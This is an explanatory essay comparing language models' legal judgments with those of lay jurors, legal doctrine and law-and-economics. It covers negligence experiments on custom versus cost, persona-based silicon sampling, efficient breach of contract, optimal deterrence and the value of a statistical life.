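# Do language models judge like lay people, lawyers or economists, and what does the answer mean for their use in law?

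## What would it mean for a model to side with lay people, with legal doctrine or with economic theory?

A language model ("model" for short) is a computer program trained first to predict text and then to answer questions as an assistant. Judges, lawyers and legal scholars have begun to ask models some of the questions that people have long answered in law: what a reasonable person would have done, what a word in a statute ordinarily means, and how a dispute should be decided. Researchers compare the models' answers with three benchmarks. Lay judgment is what people without legal training think about a case, an act or a word. Doctrine is the body of rules and tests in statutes, precedents and legal textbooks. Economic theory compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents.

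Lay judgment, legal doctrine and economic theory often lead to the same conclusion. A driver who hits a pedestrian while reading a newspaper was careless by all three standards. The standards can differ over a precaution that few people take, even though its burden is small compared with the risk it removes.

### One accident, three benchmarks

Suppose a shopkeeper puts a folding sign on the pavement every morning. A $90 weighted base that lasts a year would keep the wind from blowing the sign over. Without the base, the sign has a 1% chance each year of hitting somebody and doing $10,000 of harm. One shopkeeper in five uses such a base, but this one does not. A gust blows the sign into a cyclist, who breaks a wrist and sues for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care.

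The economic answer comes from a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for twenty-one hours, so nobody noticed the leak. To decide whether the owner was at fault for leaving the barge unattended, Hand named three quantities: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Omitting the precautions is negligent if B is less than P times L. Lawyers call this the Hand formula, though Hand assigned no numbers to the quantities.

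For the sign, P × L is 1% of $10,000, or $100. The base costs $90, which is less, so the shopkeeper was negligent. If the base cost $150, the shopkeeper would not have been negligent, because nobody should spend $150 to avoid an expected loss of $100. Both results assume that the base removes the whole risk. If it only halved the risk, it would save $50 a year, and even $90 would be too much. The calculation does not depend on what other shopkeepers usually do.

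The only way to find out what lay people would think of the shopkeeper is to ask them. But the legal scholar Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, describes two ways they might judge by what others do. If reasonable care is what the average person does, the shopkeeper was careful enough, since four in five do the same. If it is what the most careful people do, the shopkeeper was not careful enough. Jaeger sets this higher standard at about the ninetieth percentile of carefulness, admittedly as a somewhat arbitrary starting point. Under either standard, the verdict is the same at $90 and at $150. Lay people may also care about the price, or about neither the price nor what others do. Some may feel that whoever puts a sign out in the wind should pay for what it hits.

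Legal doctrine starts with the reasonable person, an imagined person whose conduct or understanding the law uses as a standard. Lawyers often trace the idea to the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), which Jaeger recounts. Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the fire destroyed his neighbour's cottages. Menlove argued that he had done his best, but the court still held him to the caution of "a man of ordinary prudence", and the law likewise makes no allowance for a shopkeeper who is bad with signs.

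Scholars still dispute whether asking what a person of ordinary prudence would do about the sign means asking how people behave or how they should behave. Courts give custom some weight but do not treat it as decisive. Hand also wrote the leading opinion on this point, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before the barge case. Two tugs had lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. With working radio receivers, the crews would have heard the forecast and taken shelter. Receivers were cheap, but only one towing line supplied them as a general practice. The tugs' owner lost. Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but "strictly it is never its measure", because a whole trade may lag behind in adopting a useful device, and so courts must have the last word.

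American law still takes roughly this position. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of accident law from the American Law Institute, compliance with custom is evidence of reasonable care but is not conclusive, as Jaeger notes. In California, a judge may tell jurors that they can "consider customs or practices in the community", an instruction the state's Court of Appeal let stand in *Doe v. USA Swimming* (2022). So the shopkeeper's lawyer may point out that four shops in five do without the base, and the cyclist's lawyer may reply that the base cost only $90.

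The second argument sounds like economics, and doctrine does include some economic reasoning. The *Restatement* lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the primary factors in judging care. These are the three quantities in Hand's formula, without the arithmetic. Scholars disagree about how close this brings doctrine to economics. Jaeger cites Benjamin Zipursky for the point that none of the fifty states defines negligence by the Hand formula, and Stephen Gilles for the point that judicial opinions in most states accept the balancing behind it. Hand himself wrote in the barge case that whether someone had to stay aboard at night might be a question on which "custom should control".

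The table sets the benchmarks side by side, using the average-conduct view as one guess at lay judgment.

| Shops that use the base | Cost of the base | Hand formula | Average conduct | Doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $90 | negligent | not negligent | open: custom favours the shopkeeper, cost the cyclist |
| 1 in 5 | $150 | not negligent | not negligent | both facts favour the shopkeeper |
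| 4 in 5 | $90 | negligent | negligent | both facts favour the cyclist |
| 4 in 5 | $150 | not negligent | negligent | open: custom favours the cyclist, cost the shopkeeper |

Only the top and bottom rows can distinguish someone who follows custom from someone who follows cost. In those rows, legal doctrine lists factors to consider but leaves the verdict to a jury. A model that sides with doctrine in such a case should therefore respond to both custom and cost without letting either decide the outcome alone, which is harder to test for than a right answer.

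### Rules and standards

Other parts of the law do supply right answers. Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix in advance the result that follows from certain facts, from standards, which call for judgment. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the 65-mile-an-hour speed limit as an example of a rule. Reasonable care is a standard. The legal economist Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while whoever judges their conduct gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules typically take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for courts and for people trying to work out beforehand what the law requires.

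If the city required every pavement sign to have a base of at least twenty kilos, anyone with a pair of scales could tell whether the shopkeeper had complied, without considering custom or cost.

The same legal problem can fall under a rule in one place and a standard in another. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses the example of a car accident with links to more than one state, where a court must first choose which state's law to apply. Wyoming judges apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while South Dakota judges apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. A researcher can mark an answer under the Wyoming rule right or wrong. Under the South Dakota standard, an unexpected answer may be a mistake or a use of the discretion that the standard allows, as Posner and Saran acknowledge. Claims that a model "follows the law" are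 therefore easier to check where the law is a rule.

### What a model learns, and from what

In the first stage of training, developers give the model a passage, have it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjust its internal numbers, or parameters, to make the right token a little more likely. They repeat this over an enormous amount of text. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, the law professor Arbel (2025) calculates that Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter, or 15 trillion in total. A model of that size cannot store all the text it was trained on. It may retain some passages word for word, but it must mostly compress the text into patterns that also work on new sentences.

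Much of that text consists of ordinary people complaining online about neighbours, arguing over who should pay for a dented car, and commenting on news reports of accidents. A model that predicts such arguments well must learn which facts make people blame each other. This is a reason to expect models to answer as lay people would.

But the training text also includes judicial opinions, statutes, contracts and lecture notes. In a judgment, the words "the defendant failed to" tend to lead into a discussion of duty and breach, while in an economics textbook they may lead to B, P and L. The model has therefore been trained on all three ways of talking about the shopkeeper, and the wording of a question can affect which one it uses. It may apply doctrine when the facts are written as a law exam question, but give a lay opinion when the same facts are told as a story about a neighbour.

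Post-training then turns the text predictor into a helpful and cautious assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, and many also reward it for answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. The effect on legal judgment is hard to predict. Arbel expects a "majoritarian bent" because prediction already favours common patterns and training on people's preferences pulls the model further towards widely held views. But a well-informed assistant does not talk like a typical juror. Arbel treats the assistant's expert voice as its default, and uses persona prompts to move the model away from it. These prompts tell the model to answer as a described person, with an age, an income, a political leaning and so on.

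Posner and Saran give two reasons why a model might apply the law strictly. Developers may have built in safeguards that favour the rule of law. Or the model may do what judges in its training text officially claim to do, which is to follow the law and not make it.

So the way models are trained gives reason to expect any of the three kinds of answer, and only experiments can show which one a model gives. Asking it directly is not enough, because a model that can recite the Hand formula may not apply it when judging the sign. Arbel adds that models are good at guessing what answer a questioner hopes for. Experimenters therefore use vignettes, short invented cases with details that vary at random, and may put each version to the model in a fresh session. A model shown the $90 base in one session and the $150 base in another cannot adjust one answer to fit the other.

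### Three ways to agree with people

A researcher who reports that a model "agrees" with lay people could mean at least three things. The model's judgments may move in the same direction as people's when a fact in the case changes (directional agreement), its ratings or numbers may match people's in size (calibration), or its answers may spread out as people's do.

An invented example shows how far these can diverge. A researcher asks twenty people to rate the shopkeeper's carelessness from 0 to 10. Ten of them read that one shop in five uses a weighted base, and the other ten read that four in five do. The researcher then asks a model for ten ratings of each version.

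| | 1 shop in 5 uses the base | 4 shops in 5 use the base |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| People's average | 4 | 6 |
| Model's ratings | 2, all ten times | 9, all ten times |
| Model's average | 2 | 9 |

The model gets the direction right, since its average and people's both rise when the precaution is more common. It fails on calibration because its average rises by seven points while people's rises by two, and it is too low in one version and too high in the other. It also fails on spread, because it gives the same answer every time while people's answers vary. This is called homogeneity, which means that model answers vary much less than people's.

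If every rating above 5 counts as a vote for negligence, three people in ten would find the shopkeeper negligent in the first version and six in ten in the second, while the model's votes would go from none in ten to all ten. A lawyer who used the model to predict a jury would expect a unanimous verdict where real jurors would split. Better calibration would not fix this. If the model had answered 4 every time in the first version and 6 every time in the second, its average ratings would have matched people's exactly, but its votes would still have gone from none to ten.

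Matching the direction of an effect is enough for a scholar who wants to know whether custom affects people's judgments at all, but not for a regulator who needs to know what share of customers will misread a contract. Arbel defines an "aligned" model by direction, partly because this avoids having to decide whether a model's 6 out of 10 means the same as a person's.

Spread matters most for silicon sampling, which uses model answers in place of human survey responses. Argyle and colleagues introduced the term in *Out of One, Many* (2022). The researcher writes a persona prompt for each imaginary respondent, asks the model the survey question once per persona, and adds up the answers. The method assumes that each call to the model is like drawing a random person from the group that the persona describes. Jang, Kim and Lee argue in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions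 They Can Describe* (2026) that post-trained models do not provide such draws. If the model gives the same answer every time it is prompted with a persona, repeating the question adds no information.

### The puzzle

The experiments so far seem to give opposite results. Arbel reports that models share lay intuitions that contradict the textbooks, including some about carelessness. Posner and Saran report in *Silicon Formalism*, and in their earlier *Judge AI* (2026), that models follow legal rules more strictly than human judges do. Lawyers would call these models formalists, because they decide by the stated law alone. Realists hold that justice, policy or sympathy also influence judges.

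Both findings could be true. Arbel had models play ordinary people and judge matters such as reasonable care, where the law leaves much to lay opinion. Posner and Saran had the model act as a judge and gave it the parties' arguments and the legal authorities. A single model might answer like a lay person in the first role and like a lawyer in the second. But the experiments also differ in their prompts, in the models they used and in what they counted as agreement, and any of these could explain part of the gap.

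## When models judge carelessness, does custom or cost weigh more?

Jaeger wrote lawsuits in which custom and cost conflict, as they do in the shopkeeper's case, and had human jurors decide them. Arbel later gave the same lawsuits to language models. Custom influenced the jurors and nearly all the models more than cost did, but cost still had a considerable effect on the models' judgments and almost none on the jurors'.

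### Four lawsuits with two changing facts

Jaeger recruited 99 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play jurors in four invented negligence suits. In one, a haulage firm buys older chemical trucks with reinforcement only at the back of the tank. A car bursts a tyre and swerves into the side of a tank, which explodes and badly burns the driver. The other suits concern a farm that did without hay-drying equipment, a computer monitor that gives off radiation, and a baldness treatment with a rare side effect. Each defendant company studied the figures, met with consultants and decided against the precaution, so lay people should be most likely to use the Hand formula in suits like these.

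Each suit closes with facts that the jurors must accept as true. Buying the older trucks raised the risk of such an explosion by one percentage point, and an explosion would do $5 million of damage, so the safer trucks would have saved other people an expected $50,000. Two other facts vary. The safer trucks cost either $25,000 more, which makes the firm negligent under the Hand formula, or $75,000 more, which does not. Either 10% or 90% of companies in the firm's position would have bought them. This 2×2 design produces four combinations. Every juror judged all four, each in a different lawsuit, and the pairing of combinations with lawsuits was random.

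The jurors read a standard Delaware instruction on negligence, gave a verdict, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. Jaeger combined the verdict and confidence into one negligence rating on what he calls a 21-point scale. A verdict of "not negligent" scores 10 minus the confidence, and a verdict of "negligent" scores 11 plus the confidence, so ratings run from 0 (certainly not negligent) to 21 (certainly negligent).

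Custom moved the ratings much more than cost did. The average rating rose from 10.27 when 10% of companies would have taken the precaution to 15.25 when 90% would have, a difference of 4.98 points, and the share of "negligent" verdicts rose from 49% to 77%. Companies that skipped a precaution worth its price averaged 13.31, and those that skipped one not worth its price averaged 12.20. Chance alone would produce a gap of 1.11 points or more about 13 times in 100, so the effect of cost is not statistically significant.

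Jurors who see four cases in a row may notice which facts change and react to those, so Jaeger looked separately at each juror's first case. The effect of custom was already present there. Jurors found the company negligent in 32 of 43 first cases where it had ignored a common precaution, and in 23 of 56 where it had ignored a rare one.

But only 19 of the 99 jurors followed custom in every case, finding a company negligent whenever it had skipped a common precaution and never when it had skipped a rare one. Five followed cost in every case, about as many as would be expected by chance. And 42% of jurors held the company negligent even when the precaution was rare and cost more than it was worth. Jaeger suspects that some of them simply thought whoever causes harm should pay for it, whether or not they were careless.

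### The same lawsuits, put to seven models

Arbel replaced the 99 jurors with 99 personas, such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who owns her home, leans Democrat and has an IQ of 102. Each persona judged all four combinations of custom and cost, each in a fresh session, whereas the human jurors could remember their earlier verdicts. Arbel then repeated the experiment without personas, leaving each model in its usual role of assistant. Seven models, 99 personas, four lawsuits and two kinds of prompt gave 5,544 answers, of which 5,529 were usable.

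The table gives the results in points on the negligence scale. "Effect of custom" is how much the average rating rises when the precaution is common rather than rare, and "effect of cost" is how much the rating rises when the precaution is cheap rather than expensive.

| Who judged | Effect of custom | Effect of cost | Custom divided by cost | Custom minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger's 99 jurors | 4.98 | 1.11 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
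| Arbel's seven models, with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| The same models, without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Medium alone, with personas | 7.42 | 1.69 | 4.4 | 5.7 |

Custom matters more than cost in every row, and in that sense Arbel reports a successful replication. But the effect of custom was about four and a half times that of cost for the people, a little over twice as large for the models with personas, and only a quarter larger for the models without them.

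The last column shows how much more negligent a company seems for skipping an expensive but common precaution than for skipping a cheap but rare one. The gap was nearly four points for the human jurors but less than two for the models without personas, so custom and cost came fairly close to a tie in those models' ratings when the two conflicted. With personas, the gap grew to more than five points, even though cost still had a larger share of the influence than it had with people. The gap could be wider than the human one because every fact had a stronger effect on the models' ratings.

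If the models only exaggerated human judgment, both effects would grow by the same factor and the ratio would stay at 4.5. With personas, the custom effect was about twice the human one and the cost effect about four times. The scale complicates this comparison because the two effects added together equal the gap between a company with both facts against it and a company with neither, which cannot exceed 21 points. Multiplying both human effects by four would give 24. Very strong reactions therefore push the ratio somewhat towards 1. This limit cannot explain why the ratio was 2.2 with personas and 1.3 without them, because the combined effect was about the same in both cases (14.1 and 15.3 points).

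Personas lowered the cost effect from 6.75 to 4.41, closer to the human 1.11, but raised the custom effect from 8.50 to 9.71, further from the human 4.98. Arbel considers this a modest net improvement, with large gains for some models and hardly any for others.

The averages also hide differences between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one that did not put custom ahead of cost when it played the personas. Its custom effect of 6.23 was nearer the human figure than Mistral Medium's, so it differed from people in how it reacted to cost. GPT-5 Chat showed a very large custom effect, and DeepSeek R1 reacted very strongly to both custom and cost. Mistral Medium came closest to people overall, and its ratio of 4.4 was almost exactly theirs. A lawyer who had picked it in advance would have done well, but the best result among seven models is partly luck, and a different model came first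 in Arbel's next experiment.

Over five thousand answers show precisely how these seven models respond to these four lawsuits, but the results may not hold for other models or lawsuits. Without personas, the 99 rounds mostly repeat the same few prompts. Jaeger also published the lawsuits in full, along with the result, years before Arbel's models appeared, so both may have been in the models' training data. Fresh sessions cannot remove what a model has learned, and Arbel grants that some leakage is possible. New lawsuits with the same structure would be a better test.

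Later studies have addressed related questions but have not repeated the experiment. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people for numerical answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable, including the share of profits that a carmaker should spend on extra safety features. They cite Arbel's work as initial evidence that models reflect some human ways of thinking about law. But they did not vary how many carmakers spend that much or what the spending achieves, so their results cannot confirm or correct the ratios in the table. The ratios also cannot safely be inferred from a model's success on other tasks. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) reran eight psychological experiments on four models of that time and found that agreement with people varied between experiments.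 The direct evidence on custom and cost still comes from Arbel's models, which date from 2025.

### Do people really ignore cost?

Arbel calls the models "social calculators". On this reading, they learned to judge carelessness from the way people talk about it, since a model that reproduced the textbooks would have put cost first. This reading fits the answers with personas better than those without. Without personas, the models responded strongly to both custom and cost, and neither decided the case alone, which is roughly what the *Restatement* requires. Jaeger similarly finds that human jurors treated custom as important but not decisive, which he considers broadly consistent with the *Restatement*. His jurors departed from doctrine by giving little weight to cost, and on that factor the models are closer to the textbooks than to the jurors.

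Economic considerations also influence the models' ratings. Without personas, cost moved those ratings by 6.75 points, more than custom moved people's ratings.

Arbel offers two explanations for why cost affects the models' judgments more than lay people's. The models may have learned from legal sources that cost ought to matter, and may give it more weight than lay people do. Or cost may also affect people's judgments, but too slightly for an experiment with 99 jurors to detect. Arbel proposes a larger human study to see whether the measured effect on people rises towards the effect on the models.

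By Arbel's calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the human cost effect runs from −0.35 to 2.56 points. If the true effect were at the top of that range, the human ratio would be about 2, and the models with personas would match it. The human ratio of 4.5 is therefore much less certain than it looks. An effect of 4.41 points, however, is well outside the range, and the experiment was big enough to detect an effect of that size if people had one.

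Jaeger also ran a second experiment, with 111 new jurors, to answer the complaint that his first had made the contrast in custom stronger than the contrast in cost. This time the precaution cost either a ninth of the expected harm or nine times as much. In the truck case, the firm could have prevented an expected loss of $100,000 for an extra $11,111 or for an extra $900,000. Under the Hand formula, omitting the precaution is clearly negligent at the lower cost and clearly not at the higher one. Yet the average rating was 13.53 when the precaution was cheap and 13.70 when it was expensive, a tiny difference in the wrong direction. Custom again affected the ratings, by about 3.0 points.

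Jaeger's test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.5 to 1.1 points for the effect of cost in the second experiment. People may therefore be slightly sensitive to cost, and Jaeger warns that failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none. A new study of the same design would need roughly 400 jurors to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect. It would be worth running, but it is unlikely to find a human figure near 4.41, let alone 6.75.

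Legal and economic sources are therefore the likelier explanation for most of the gap. A small pilot is consistent with this. Before the first experiment, Jaeger gave the lawsuits to a class of law-and-economics students at Vanderbilt University, and almost all of them decided by cost alone. The figures in the lawsuits are evidently clear enough for readers with the right training to use. The models' training text contains plenty of economics, and some of it may well have affected their verdicts. But nobody has traced the effect to particular texts, and it could also come from post-training. Arbel suggests comparing models before and after that stage.

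A model that responds to cost may not be applying the Hand formula, either. Lowering the price of the trucks from $75,000 to $25,000 takes it below the $50,000 of expected harm, but even someone who has never heard of Hand may find it meaner to refuse a small expense than a large one. A researcher could test which explanation is right by varying the price in steps. The rating should jump once, at $50,000, and stay flat elsewhere if the model is applying the Hand formula, but fall gradually as the price rises if the model is judging meanness.

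Jaeger's third experiment similarly varied custom, with 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 90% of companies said to take the precaution. People judged the defendant more harshly as that share grew. The average rating rose from 10.85 at 0% to 15.77 at 90%, with no clear jump at 50%, so people did not seem to ask whether most companies would have taken the precaution.

### Custom as a clue to cost and risk

Even a juror who cares only about efficiency has a reason to consider custom. Companies do not usually spend money on useless equipment, so if 90% of them buy reinforced trucks, the trucks are probably worth having. If three-quarters of worthwhile precautions become common but only a quarter of wasteful ones do, a juror who starts with even odds that the trucks are worthwhile should raise the odds to three to one after learning that they are common. This juror will judge the haulage firm more harshly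 because of custom, while reasoning just as an economist would. If people or models reason this way, a large effect of custom is weak evidence that they reject economics.

But the jurors in these lawsuits don't need custom as a clue to whether a precaution is worth its price, because they are told the price, the risk and the loss and must take all three as true. If the trucks cost $75,000 and prevent $50,000 of harm, they are a bad buy even if 90% of companies have bought them, so an economist would ignore the 90%.

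The lawsuits in Jaeger's third experiment, unlike those in the first two, gave no figures on whether the precaution was worth its cost. Moving from 10% to 90% raised the rating by about 4.0 points without the figures, and by 5.0 and 3.0 points with them. If custom mattered mainly as a stand-in for missing figures, its effect should have been larger without them. The comparison is rough because the experiments used separate groups of people, and the third had only 60 participants and an extra lawsuit, but it gives no sign that supplying the figures made people care less about custom.

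*How to make a reasonable person*, by Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, also suggests that people value normality for its own sake. The researchers gave people eleven stories in which somebody's conduct ends in harm. One group rated how normal each of the defendant's characteristics and actions was, from 1 to 7. Another group chose which of them a reasonable person in the same situation would share. Each extra point of normality multiplied the odds of being chosen by about 3.7, and normality was the best of the three predictors tested. The list included hair colour and hobbies, which have no bearing on the cost of a precaution. However, choosing the traits of a reasonable person is not the same as finding a defendant negligent, and "normal" can mean proper as well as common.

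Custom might still work as a clue if jurors find the figures hard to use or do not trust them. They may doubt that $5 million captures what an explosion does to people, and rely on what other companies do instead. This explanation is plausible for people but less so for the models without personas, since they clearly used the figures and custom still moved their ratings by 8.50 points. However, a model may have learned from its training text to link "common" with "worthwhile", and may apply that link even when the figures make it redundant.

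An experiment could test whether jurors treat custom as a clue to whether a precaution is worthwhile or as a standard in itself, by varying the reason the precaution is common. Some jurors would read that 90% of companies bought the reinforced trucks after weighing the risks. Others would read that 90% bought them because the only dealer in the region stocked nothing else. In the second version, the companies' choices are not evidence of whether the trucks are worth their price. If custom then stops mattering to jurors, they had been using it as a clue. If it matters as much as before, they blame the firm for being different.

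The wording of the law would also be worth varying. The Delaware instruction relies on ordinary care, which Jaeger acknowledges arguably fits custom better than cost. He doubts that an instruction written around costs and benefits would change many human verdicts, because jurors tend to follow their own sense of justice whatever the instruction. Models may well be easier to sway, given how much a few lines about Mary Alvarez can change their answers.

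## Do models follow economic theory where most people reject it?

Cost affected the models' judgments of carelessness more than the jurors'. Law and economics, which assesses legal rules by their costs and benefits, also recommends breaking some contracts, punishing offenders more when they are hard to catch, and putting a price on the lives that a safer car would save. Many people dislike all three ideas. Each involves a calculation with a right answer and a decision about whether to act on the result, and a model can get the calculation right without recommending that anyone act on it.

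### Breaking a contract for profit

Suppose a carpenter agrees to build a kitchen for $10,000. Before work starts, a hotel offers the carpenter a job in the same weeks for $5,000 more profit. Another carpenter would charge the homeowner $13,000 for the same kitchen. If the first carpenter takes the hotel job and pays the homeowner $3,000, the homeowner still gets the kitchen for $10,000 overall, and the carpenter is $2,000 better off. Economists call this an efficient breach, because somebody gains and nobody loses. Lawyers call the $3,000 expectation damages, meaning enough money to leave the homeowner as well off as if the carpenter had kept the contract. Breach is efficient here whenever the hotel job brings in more than $3,000 in extra profit.

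Most people think breaking a promise is wrong even if the promise-breaker pays. The standard evidence is *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract* (Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron, 2009). In one of its experiments, described in *Breach Is For Suckers* (Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman, 2010), people chose the damages for a breach themselves and then rated how immoral the breach would be if the contractor paid that amount. On average they asked for 2.19 times the expectation damages, which would be about $6,570 for the kitchen, but still rated the breach above 5 on a scale from 1 (not immoral) to 7 (extremely immoral). For a home renovation, 75% thought the contractor ought to do the work rather than pay, and 66.7% thought a court should order it.

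An economist could defend some of the extra money, because lawsuits are slow and expensive and courts leave out losses that are hard to prove, so awards often fall short of what the victim lost. But people also seem to object to the betrayal itself. Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron compared a contractor who left for a better-paid job with one who could not finish because a careless neighbour had caused a gas leak. The homeowner lost the same amount in both cases, but people tended to make the neighbour pay only for the loss, and wanted to punish the contractor who left. They were also harsher on contractors who broke a contract to make more money than on those who did so to avoid losing money. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman argue that a breach makes its victims feel like suckers, especially when the other side meant to break the deal and profited from it.

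Even so, many people will break a deal if the profit is large enough. In *Demand for Breach*, Wilkinson-Ryan (2024) offered people various sums to break a deal with a partner in a laboratory game. Of these people, 18.6% were willing to do it for any profit, 27.9% refused even the highest offer, and the rest required some amount in between.

Models disagree about breach even more sharply. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, collected 158,388 decisions from five models on whether someone should break a contract for a better opportunity when damages would fully compensate the other side. Every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001. Yet GPT-5 recommended breach every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. Rizner, who works on AI products at the legal software company Filevine, suggests that the models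 have different norms built in, since their arithmetic was the same.

GPT-5 therefore gave the economist's advice, and Claude Opus 4.1 gave advice closer to most people's morals. But such advice isn't necessarily a moral judgment. An adviser might oppose breach only because it risks a lawsuit or a damaged reputation, or recommend it while still considering it wrong. To compare models with people directly, researchers would have to ask the models Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron's questions about how much the contractor should pay and how immoral the breach would still be.

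One result allows models and people to be compared by the direction of the effect. Some contracts contain a liquidated-damages clause, in which the parties agree beforehand what a breach will cost. If the clause names the same sum that a court would award, it should not affect an economist's advice. But Wilkinson-Ryan found in an earlier experiment that people are more willing to break a contract that has such a clause. The clause also made the models more likely to recommend breach, raising the share of such answers by 8.9 percentage points on average and by 18.1 points for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5's share could not rise because it was already at 100%.

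This reaction need not be a mistake. Shavell (2009) argues in *Why Breach of Contract May Not Be Immoral* that contracts leave many situations unaddressed, so a breach does not always violate a promise that the parties meant to apply. The homeowner and the carpenter probably never discussed what should happen if a hotel called. A clause that sets a payment for breach suggests that they did consider one of them backing out, which makes paying look more like keeping the deal.

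### Punishing more when offenders are hard to catch

Suppose a factory saves $300,000 by dumping waste that does $500,000 of harm, and the victims trace the waste to the factory only one time in four. If the factory pays just for the harm when it is caught, dumping costs it $125,000 on average and is profitable. To make the average payment equal the harm, a court must order the factory to pay $2 million each time it is caught. Of that, $500,000 is compensation and $1.5 million is punitive damages, the extra money a court orders as a punishment and a warning.

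In general, if the harm is H and the chance of having to pay is p, total damages should be H divided by p. Economists call this optimal deterrence. If the factory always has to pay, compensation is enough, so punitive damages should be zero, however shameful its conduct.

*Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 1999) tested whether people punish this way. The participants were 699 people in Phoenix, Arizona, who were eligible for jury service. Each read three personal injury cases, including one about a hospital that had ignored complaints about a careless surgeon. The victim had already won $200,000 in compensation, and participants had to decide on punitive damages. They read that a company in this situation pays in only 1 out of 100, 1 out of 10 or 1 out of 5 cases. Their instructions named deterrence as one purpose of the award.

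The table compares their awards with what the formula would give. The jurors' averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few enormous awards.

| Chance that the company has to pay | Punitive damages under the formula | Jurors' average award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $19,800,000 | $894,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,800,000 | $973,000 |
| 1 in 5 | $800,000 | $1,012,000 |

The formula's award falls by a factor of about 25 from the top row to the bottom. The jurors' awards rose slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. The jurors came close to the formula in the bottom row only because they awarded about a million dollars whatever the odds were.

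These jurors may have cared about deterrence without seeing how it depends on the chance of getting caught. Schkade and colleagues therefore questioned 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where first-year courses teach the theory. Of these students, 75% opposed a proposal to punish tax cheats more severely in Utah than in California because Utah had fewer tax inspectors. The students also read about an injured worker whose employer had taken no safety precautions. A judge had cancelled the punitive damages because the employer was certain to have to compensate the worker, and 84% of the students disagreed with that decision.

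Schkade and colleagues acknowledge that, in the tax question, students may have objected to treating two states differently rather than to deterrence itself. The employer case does not have this problem, and even more students rejected the economic answer there. Schkade and colleagues think punitive awards start from outrage at what the defendant did, and the chance of getting caught usually has little effect on outrage.

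Giving jurors the formula does not solve the problem either. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi had 353 people eligible for jury service apply such formulas to a series of cases, and few arrived at the right amounts. When a lawyer asked for a particular sum, or the news reported a similar award, people abandoned the formula and set their awards around that number.

### Putting a price on safety

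Cost-benefit analysis of safety requires a value for preventing a death. Economists usually infer it from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept $910 a year for an added 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. This amount is called the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation was using the $9.1 million figure by 2015.

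Suppose a carmaker could redesign an electrical system for $40 million and prevent ten expected deaths. If it values a life at $3 million, the redesign is worth $30 million, which is less than it costs. At $9.1 million a life, the redesign is worth $91 million, more than twice its cost. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore favour either decision, depending on the value the carmaker places on a life.

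Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, used the $40 million redesign to test whether jurors punish companies for doing such a calculation. The 489 participants, all eligible for jury service, read that people had died and that the company had already paid compensation. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had decided against the redesign. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, gives these results, including some from a later study with 206 people:

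| What the company did before rejecting the redesign | Median punitive award |
|---|---|
| No analysis | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, as in court awards | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as regulators then did | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer that the company did not use (later study) | $3 million |
| Analysis that the company explained and defended (later study) | $1 million |

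The company that analysed the risks most carefully, using the regulators' figure of $3 million, received the heaviest punishment. Viscusi suspects that this figure worked as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards itself. Jurors who wanted to teach the company to value life more may have felt they had to award well above it. His accounts differ on whether an analysis also made jurors more likely to award punitive damages at all, but 85% already favoured them when the company had done no analysis.

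People may be punishing knowledge as well as calculation. A company that had weighed the expected deaths knew what it was accepting, while the company without an analysis did not believe that the risk was significant. Knowledge cannot explain why the award went from $3.5 million to $10 million, though, because both of those companies had done an analysis. When the company explained that similar studies had led to stronger doors and other improvements, the share of people favouring punitive damages fell to 76% and the median award to $1 million. Some of the hostility therefore seems to come from what the calculation suggests about the company's attitude.

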